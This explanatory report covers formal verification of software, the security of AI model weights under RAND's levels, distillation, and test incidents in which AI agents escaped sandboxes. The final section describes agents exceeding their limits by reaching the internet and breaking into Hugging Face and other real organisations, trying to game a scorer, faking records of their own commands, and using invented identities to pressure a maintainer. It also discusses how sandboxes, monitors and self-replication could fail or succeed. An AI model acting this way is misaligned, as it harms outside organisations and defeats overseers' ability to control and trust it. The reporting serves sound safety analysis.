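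Now suppose the programmer types i ≤ n instead of i < n. With a list of 10 numbers, the program will read position 10 if asked, although that position doesn't exist. A tester who tries positions 0, 5, 9 and 50 will see nothing wrong. But the proof must now derive i < n from i ≤ n, which doesn't follow when i equals n, so the checker rejects it.

The specification can also be too weak. If it contained only the first requirement, a program that always returned "error" would satisfy it, and the checker would accept a correct proof of this even though the program was useless.

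### seL4 and the helicopter

Proofs about real software are much longer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code matches an abstract description of how the kernel should behave. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. The proofs now run to roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C.

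In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, DARPA tested whether such methods could stop attackers. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and specialists then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA (2025) reports that a "red team" of professional attackers took over the systems remotely when the programme began, and that the researchers then used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code.

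*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* recounts the helicopter's test in February 2017, when it took off from a Boeing site in Arizona and flew a route without the safety pilot touching the controls. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes an attack during the flight by malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

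The red team had the design documents and source code, which made this a harder test than most, but one team's failure can't show that nobody would succeed. DARPA adds that nobody has hacked the system since, though few attackers have had access to a research helicopter. The result is perhaps most useful as an example of containment, because attackers got into parts of the helicopter and the software around the flight controls kept them from going further. Computerworld reports that the project that brought seL4 to the helicopter cost US$18 million over four and a half years.

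### Proofs written by AI

AI can now do part of this work. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 seL4 theorems that were not in its training data. It proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. But Zhang and colleagues' model was given the relevant definitions and many smaller results that people had already proved. Deciding which smaller results a large proof needs is much of the work, so proving about half of the theorems was not equivalent to doing half of the original 20 person-years of work.

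A proof for the compiler CertiCoq is closer to a complete job. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that Claude Code proved that one of the compiler's steps preserves the meaning of the programs it transforms. The researchers gave general guidance and reviewed the proof, but seldom had to help with the reasoning. The proof covers only programs that finish running, so it does not apply to a server meant to run forever.

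Metz, in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, reports that start-ups such as &Truth want AI to produce, in hours or days, proofs that take experts years. Metz also notes that software is messier than mathematics and that someone must first specify how a program should behave. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), another attempt to automate seL4 proofs, treats writing specifications and constructing proofs as separate tasks that each take immense human effort. The results on seL4 and CertiCoq concern constructing proofs.

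People can rely on a proof from an AI model they don't trust, because the checker tests every step regardless of who wrote it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a proof counted only if the checker found no errors, nothing remained to be proved, and the model had not used commands that skip a step. A model that tries to deceive users with a false proof should therefore fail. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, and prevent the AI from changing either, but they don't have to read 200,000 lines of proof.

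The checker must also be sound. An AI model good at finding flaws might find one in the checker and use it to get a false proof accepted. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the checker small and running each proof through a second checker written by another team.

### What a proof leaves open

Even a valid proof applies only to the program and conditions it describes. If the specification allows every employee to read the payroll, a program can expose the payroll to all of them and still be proven correct. A proof about source code also normally assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. Altman has suggested that AI may find hardware-level bugs beyond what defenders usually expect of a hacker, and such a bug could defeat software that contains no errors.

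A system's security also depends on the parts that have no proofs. The helicopter's designers had to ensure that a compromised camera could not reach the flight controls. If a developer had given the camera software that access for convenience, much of the protection would have been lost. Attackers can also get in through people, and no proof about an operating system would have stopped the hackers who obtained passwords from Twitter's employees.

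### How fast replacement could go

IFP proposes moving 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust before 2030 for $100 million. This looks affordable based on the Bun port, where computing cost about 31 cents per line. At that rate, computing for 100 million lines would cost about $31 million. Ten engineers could port that much code, equivalent to about 187 projects of Bun's size, in about seven months if each took 11 days per project. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a job advertisement that sets out a Microsoft engineer's similar goal of removing all C and C++ from the company by 2030, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month.

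But Bun was an easy case in some respects, with an unusually thorough test suite and an owner who wanted the change. The stable release still took about three months after the merge. Many open-source libraries have only a few volunteers, who may not know Rust. In 2025 DARPA was still funding basic research on translating C, through a $5 million award to four universities (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

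Installing the new software could take longer than writing it. IFP concedes that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because operators fear disrupting it. As a hypothetical example, if all the new code were ready in 2030 and an operator replaced a tenth of its remaining old systems each year, 59% of the old systems would still be running in 2035. Such a delay is realistic for equipment that people expect to last for decades.

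Without AI, formal proof is too slow for large programs. At seL4's rate of 435 lines per person-year, proving the more than 20 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 46,000 person-years, and probably more because larger programs have more interactions between their parts. If AI cut the effort to a hundredth, a government could fund the remaining 460 person-years, but somebody would still have to write a specification for the whole kernel.

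Attackers' tools are improving much faster than operators replace equipment. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold in three years, though attacks would not become 200 times as successful. Better models would also speed up rewriting and proving software, but they would do less to help a water company replace its controllers sooner. On the sceptical estimate, much of today's vulnerable software will therefore still be in use when attackers have far better tools, and defenders will need patches, monitoring and isolated networks well into the 2030s.

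The systems that matter most for an existential catastrophe may need less code replaced. An AI developer could start with the software that confines a model or protects its weights, and a government could start with its missile-warning computers or the secure chips that might monitor an agreement on AI. The seL4 kernel is small enough to prove correct because it does so little, and designers can use it to isolate larger programs that have no proof. They must still decide which of those programs may communicate, and a mistake there could let an attacker through even if the kernel worked perfectly.

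## Theft of AI model weights

AI developers have an unusual need for secure software, because they cannot recall a model once someone has stolen a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes who might try to steal a model, how they could do it, and how strong the defences would have to be to stop them. It draws on past attacks and on interviews with more than 30 people from governments, security firms and AI companies. Its five-level scale is still the usual way to describe how well a company protects its models.

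### Why weights differ from other secrets

A model's weights are the product of everything its developer spent on data, chips and research. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By 2025 the most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars and might soon cost billions, according to a paper by Hamza Chaudry in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Stealing a finished model would cost a tiny fraction of that. Running one is also cheap, at under half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's estimate, or less than $5,000 for a billion.

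A stolen copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original on any suitable computers, and the developer can't cancel it the way it can cancel a stolen password. Most stolen designs, by contrast, still leave the thief with a lot of work to do. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. China stole many of the plans, but it still had to build an aircraft.

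The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary drives but is far too much to memorise. An engineer can, however, memorise a model's architecture (its structure before training). Because the weights are so large, defenders can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the model. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. The table assumes a model of 2 terabytes and about 4 bytes of text per token.

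| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Tokens the model can send users per second |
|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes per second | 4.4 hours | about 31 million |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 250,000 |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 2,500 |

A strict limit also restricts legitimate use. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and harm the business. A company could give each of many machines its own low limit, but an attacker controlling several machines could copy a different part of the weights file from each.

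Some secrets at AI companies are much smaller than model weights. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though the risk was not immediate and widespread. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* adds that a hostile state that stole these discoveries, or made them itself, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data. A mathematical method might fill only a few pages, and limits on outgoing data would not stop an employee from remembering it.

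### Who might steal a model, and how

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defines a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password, regular software updates | Not specified |
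| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, security reviews by outsiders | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, devices banned near the weights | 4 |
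| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, constant supervision of anyone with access | 8 |

The most capable states can carry out the standard operations of level 4 more than 100 times a year, but they make only a handful of top-priority attempts. RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority attempts, and it considered level 5 unattainable in 2024.

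*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. An attacker could exploit a software flaw, steal a password, break the system that controls access, or find a forgotten copy that nobody protected. Others could query the model extensively enough to reconstruct it, pick up signals leaking from its hardware, or enter the building. They could also go through a supplier, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. Attackers have already used nearly all of these methods against other targets. Some are very cheap. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 are realistic only for the two strongest classes of attacker.

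Excellent protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose a company has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker in each of the nine categories, and the attacker tries them all. If the attempts are independent, the company has only a 63% chance of stopping all nine. Making one category perfectly secure raises that chance to just 66%.

The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, but they disagreed so much about the top levels that the upper half of the scale is partly guesswork. Some thought that the measures for level 3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They agreed that confidential computing is valuable. The chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area, so even an intruder who controls the operating system can't read them.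 Chaudry notes that it is still difficult to extend this protection across the large clusters of chips used for training.

AI also changes what each level requires. RAND defined the levels by the attackers they should stop, and it warned that the difficulty of some attack methods might change substantially. Only rich states used to have a large supply of zero-days. If criminals get a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, a company could fall below level 3 even if it kept all its defences. But AI developers have the newest models first and can use them to search their own systems for flaws. Level 4 already requires a security team that can discover zero-days.

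### Where the leading companies stand

Several AI companies have published policies that set safety measures, including security, according to a model's abilities. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans, and it offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint.

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. By then, Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers in 2022, including Ladish, to a few dozen people.

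The Federation of American Scientists gathered about fifty experts in July 2025 to discuss AI and cyber risk. Participants said that many developers still protected their models more like a university or start-up than like the owner of a technology important to national security. They also worried that companies might not detect a break-in for a long time, or might learn of it only from someone else. These are informed opinions, not inspection findings, and the Future of Life Institute, which funded the event, is concerned with extreme risks from AI.

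The most recent estimate is from the *Financial Times*, which reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not confirm this, according to Daily Sabah. World Journal quotes a former White House official named Rosen, who has studied both companies' security and now directs research at a think tank. Rosen said the companies had not fully reached level 3 and were far from the security they would need against a state such as China.

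Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that Anthropic acknowledged a need to invest more against advanced state attackers and called for cooperation with government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also mentions an August 2026 risk report in which Anthropic admitted gaps in its protection against state hackers and insiders. OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them.

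If Ladish's guess and the newspaper's sources are both right, these companies have gained less than one level in nearly three years, while their models became able to break into networks. Both estimates are rough, however, and a company can improve a lot without reaching the next level.

Higher security levels are expensive and slow down research. A company would have to disconnect systems from the internet, control its suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to its models. Ladish guessed that level 5 might take a third of a company's budget and, based on RAND's work, thought the necessary research could take as long as five years. A company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors.

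The company would also bear the whole cost of protection but only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a theft has a 10% chance of happening each year and would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $95 billion. Preventing it would be worth up to $500 million a year to the company but up to $10 billion a year to society. Participants at the 2025 meeting proposed closing this gap with liability for harm, insurance, or security conditions in government contracts. Government agencies could also help directly, since they know more than companies do about how foreign intelligence services operate.

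### Leaks, but no confirmed theft of a leading closed model

As of early December 2026, no state or criminal group seems to have been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A Meta language model leaked online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Neither leak led to a catastrophe, but those models were far weaker than today's.

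*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters article by Alper, reports that few thefts of weights are known. It also reports that around the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, sent letters asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to illegally access their weights. If the companies answer, outsiders may be able to judge for the first time how often attackers try.

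The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A thief would have good reason to keep quiet, and a company that feared for its reputation might too.

### From a stolen model to a catastrophe

A malicious group with a stolen model could remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or ask it for help with a biological weapon. Ladish's research group removed the safeguards from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars.

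The weakest step in this argument is the one from the model's help to harm on a global scale. To build a biological weapon, a group would still need materials, equipment and people who can work in a laboratory. The attackers most able to steal weights from a company at level 3 are states, and few governments would want a catastrophe that could kill their own citizens. A terrorist group would more likely get the weights indirectly, for example after a state failed to protect its copy or an insider posted them online.

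A state or company might instead steal a model to catch up. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single theft. Suppose a careful developer has a year's lead and plans to spend part of it testing its next model. If a rival steals its current model, the lead disappears and the developer may cut the tests short. The rival took a risk to get the model, so it is unlikely to be patient either.

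How much time the developer loses depends on how fast the rival can build on the stolen model. Suppose the rival has less computing power and progresses half as fast, so in a year it covers what the developer covers in six months. With the developer's original lead of 12 months of work, it could have stopped for the whole year and still been ahead. After the theft, it could stop for only six months of the year without ending the year behind. If the rival progressed at a tenth of the developer's speed, the developer could stop for almost 11 months. But a rival with lasting access to the developer's network could copy each new model as it was finished, so the developer could not keep a lead.

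The weakest assumption in this chain is that the developer would have used its lead for safety. A company already racing domestic competitors as fast as it could would have had little caution to give up. Even so, this is probably the most likely consequence of theft, because states have the ability to steal the weights and an obvious reason to.

A stolen model could also be dangerous in itself. A developer might suspect that its newest model would deceive or disobey people given the chance, and keep it on isolated machines under close watch. Ladish points out that plans for getting useful work out of such a model require great caution from the people running it. People willing to steal a model under competitive pressure are unlikely to be that careful. They may not know about the problem, since the developer's test results might not be stored with the weights.

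The danger grows with the number of operators. If each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of the model, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1% with one operator and about 26% with 30. The 26% figure assumes that the failures are independent. It is quite possible that every copy shares one fault, in which case operators will tend to lose control together or not at all.

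The least certain step in this argument is whether a model that escapes its operator's control could do lasting harm before people shut it down. That depends partly on whether it could copy itself to machines they don't control. Someone who doubts that any AI system could resist a determined effort to stop it will think that a thief who runs a stolen model carelessly mainly endangers themselves.

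### Distillation

A company can imitate a model without access to its weights by sending it a very large number of questions, recording the answers, and training its own model to respond the same way. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. RAND includes it among its 38 methods because the report covers imitation as well as copying.

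Distillation differs from theft in ways that matter for catastrophic risk. A thief gets the exact model, whereas distillation produces an imitation whose quality also depends on the imitator's own model, chips and skill. To limit distillation, a developer can look for and close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. It can also prevent direct distillation by giving outsiders no access to the model, but a thief might still take the weights.

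In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six AI firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar complaints about companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities extracted from American models, and says that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

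Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations and has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers. The article also cites a claim that an American company, Thinking Machines, used distillation too, generating early training data for one of its models with a Moonshot model, among others.

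Senior American officials have called distillation "stealing". But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, written after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the model's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work. The House report makes a stronger claim, but the public cannot judge all of the evidence for it because the report has a classified annex.

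Distillation can lead to some of the same harm as theft. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the distilled model if its developer releases the weights. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which would benefit commercially from a crackdown on distillation. The point about safeguards is still sound, because a model trained only to imitate useful answers has not learned when to refuse.

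Better protection of the weights does not prevent distillation, in which competitors train their own models on a model's outputs. Closing suspicious accounts helps only against direct distillation, and foreign developers have also bought records of other people's conversations with the models, made through legitimate accounts. A company could therefore reach security level 5 and still see competitors imitate its public models. Level 5 would help most with models that are too dangerous to release.

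### Open models and scarce chips

If open-weight models take only 4 to 7 months to match any model a thief could steal, which is the lag AISI found on cyber tasks, then preventing theft delays a thief's access to those capabilities by only that long. That delay alone would hardly justify spending a third of a company's budget on protection.

The value of delaying misuse by a few months depends on how quickly society can prepare. Suppose a new model creates a 1% chance of disaster each month that it is in the wrong hands, until defenders are ready. If they need 8 months, a theft after one month leaves 7 months of exposure and a total risk of about 7%. If nobody steals the model but an open-weight equivalent appears after 6 months, the exposure is 2 months and the risk about 2%. If defenders need two years, however, preventing the theft cuts the risk only from about 21% to 17%.

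Securing weights improves safety much less if developers keep publishing the weights of equally dangerous models. RAND similarly says that there is no value in protecting copies of a model that is already public. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 urging governments not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies consider such models useful for defence. Governments could still decide case by case, since a particular model may be too dangerous to release even if most are not.

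Another objection, that a stolen model is useless without a great deal of computing power, is true only of some uses. A 2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take a few more. A criminal group could rent that many. Running thousands of copies at once, or training a better successor, takes far more. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer.

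The shortage of chips should therefore slow a rival that wants to build on a stolen model, but it offers little protection against a small group that wants to run one copy for a few weeks. The shortage may also not last. A White House official said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or located in Thailand and accessed remotely.

### Secrecy and sabotage

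Strict security could help a company or government hide misconduct. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. If those people ignored a failed safety test, or used the model to gain political power, hardly anyone else would be able to notice. Existential risk includes permanent oppression, so a small group's secret control of a very powerful model is the same kind of danger that security is supposed to prevent.

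A company can protect a model's weights and still let outsiders check how they are used. Inspectors can query the model through a restricted interface without being able to copy it. The company can also make both theft and insider misuse harder by requiring two people to approve any sensitive action and by keeping records that its own executives cannot alter. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. A spy could bribe or impersonate an inspector, but a few vetted inspectors would add little to the risk from the company's own staff.

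Perfect security might also weaken a form of deterrence that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. It depends partly on rivals being able to sabotage each other's AI projects. A government may decide not to seek dominance through AI if it expects other governments to disrupt its work. If nobody could disrupt its work, it would have less reason to hold back, and its rivals might even attack early, while they still could.

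However, a developer can guard against theft without guarding equally against sabotage. A thief has to get the weights out, while a saboteur may only need to corrupt a training run or cut the power to a data centre. Encrypting the weights and limiting outgoing data make theft harder but do not protect the power supply. An isolated network would hinder both, so preventing theft starts to conflict with deterrence by sabotage near level 5. This gives companies at about level 3 little reason to stay there, since weak security also lets a rival copy the model instead of stopping the project. Deterrence would then also fail, because two governments would hold the dangerous model instead of one.

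## AI agents that broke into other organisations during tests

The security around an AI model has to prevent the model from escaping as well as prevent theft. In July 2026, during tests at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents got onto the internet from supposedly isolated machines. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although nobody had instructed them to attack it.

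### The test and the agents

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, in order to measure their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet.

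About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Two staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

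Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so the trouble came mostly from agents that were stuck.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents were not supposed to communicate. In May, during earlier training, one of them left a note on the internal software service asking for a file. Others found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month agents were also using a flaw in the service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people in charge of security incidents were not made aware of its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym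 and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

The agents had a new message board by the next day. About 1,200 of them used it over the following five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned tasks to the rest. The agents found further flaws in the service, regained internet access and collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

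From 11 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face itself. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level control of several clusters (groups of connected servers).

OpenAI did not stop this attack. The main coordinating agents had all stopped by early on 12 July, many of them at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, had detected the intruders. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had attacked it but did not know whose system it was.

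Meanwhile, agents went further into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alarm on 19 July prompted an investigation, and OpenAI connected the two cases the next day. It shut down the test and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model.

Safeguards intended to hinder attackers got in the way of Hugging Face's investigation. The investigators wanted AI to help them read the log of the attack, which came to about 17,600 actions in a reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Because the log was full of attack commands, the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests, and the investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The attacking agents had run without such safeguards.

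### What the agents were after

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR instead thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the new message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version actually checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

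The agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, though a few refused. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part. OpenAI describes one agent that did not attack a real company until another posted a "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But human investigators rely on the same records, and METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler fakes.

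METR's account has other weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for METR's three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and they admit it could have misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from the report. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, but the account of motives is less certain because it relies heavily on passages that an AI model selected and summarised.

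### Other tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a problem the institute discovered on 28 July in its own tests.

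| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | They exploited flaws in an internal service | Through a connection left open by mistake | AISI allowed it deliberately |
| What their instructions said | Use only the specified vulnerability | There is no internet access | Nothing about what was off limits online |
| Extent | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 6 of 141,006 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
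| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | AISI, about three days after the first action |

Only OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement. Anthropic's were in a misconfigured environment, and because their instructions ruled out internet access, they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. This is only a partial excuse, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued the attack.

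Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging, but one good result is weak evidence because the three models in these incidents faced different situations.

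AISI's agents tried to deceive people. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

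### Security as a barrier to loss of control

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Developers cannot yet rule this out for a new model, so they also plan for it. They can run the model in a sandbox, give it few permissions, monitor what it does and shut it down if it misbehaves. These safeguards depend on computer security, because the sandbox is software, the permissions consist of accounts and keys, and the monitor relies on records that the model may be able to change. A model that can find flaws in a browser can also look for flaws in these safeguards.

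OpenAI has begun using existing models to search the sandbox for flaws, but this only partly solves the problem. A new model has to run somewhere before anyone knows how capable it is, so it may first run in a sandbox that only weaker models have checked.

Tests also involve many attempts. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure), the chance of an escape would be about 1% in a test with 100 agents and about 86% in a test with 20,000. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Once one agent had found a way out, the message board allowed others to use it too.

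OpenAI's layers of protection also shared a weak point, an internal service that agents used to exchange messages, reach the internet and gain administrator powers. A weakness in that service therefore undermined the agents' isolation both from one another and from the outside world.

### What a lasting loss of control would take

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers, so they stopped when OpenAI's runs ended. To escape permanently, an AI system would have to copy its weights to machines that its developer does not control. It would also need enough computing power there to keep running, and it would have to make new copies faster than people removed existing ones.

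None of the July incidents went that far. OpenAI's summary of what the agents took from Hugging Face lists credentials, code and data, but no model weights. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of its three cases. Hacked servers can provide computing power, but most lack the high-end chips that a large model needs.

Renting computing power would require money and often proof of identity. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, and it tried several ways to get money for one, all of which failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it. This is a much smaller achievement than renting a cluster of chips, but it shows some persistence in getting round identity checks.

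The evidence on avoiding removal is mixed. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some agents mistook the resulting errors for a technical fault and waited. But on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Deleting or stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the keys and code would still have been there.

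In 2025, AISI's RepliBench tested the component skills of self-replication separately: obtaining resources, copying weights out, installing a model on new machines and keeping it running there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 types of task. Models could rent cloud machines and get weights past simple defences, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. RepliBench concluded that those models posed no credible threat of self-replication. That conclusion is of little use for the models of 2026, which are far better at hacking. But success on separate tasks does not show that a model could complete the whole sequence while people were trying to stop it.

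An AI system might not need to leave its developer's data centres, which already hold its weights and the chips to run them. If it controlled the machines there, it could try to run hidden copies of itself among the ordinary research jobs. The agents' control of an OpenAI research cluster makes this easier to imagine, although they were apparently still working on the test. OpenAI responded by rebuilding the cluster, which would probably have removed any hidden copies on it. It is harder to notice in time that agents have taken control. OpenAI understood what its agents had done ten weeks after the first note on the internal service.

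### Poor isolation or a warning

Some critics blame the incident mainly on OpenAI's carelessness. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI could also have cut the test machines off completely and loaded the necessary software in advance, though this would have made some tests less realistic.

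OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. It already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but was not using it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI obtained both results after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The agents were also easy to monitor because they wrote down their plans openly, which a model trying to deceive its developers might not do.

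Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company they recognised as off limits. Some of AISI's agents tried to deceive strangers even though they did not have to break out of anything. OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot", which seems fair. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is reassuring about what the agents would have done next, but less so about future models, because it means that an AI system can attack outsiders and tamper with records without any hostile or long-term aim.

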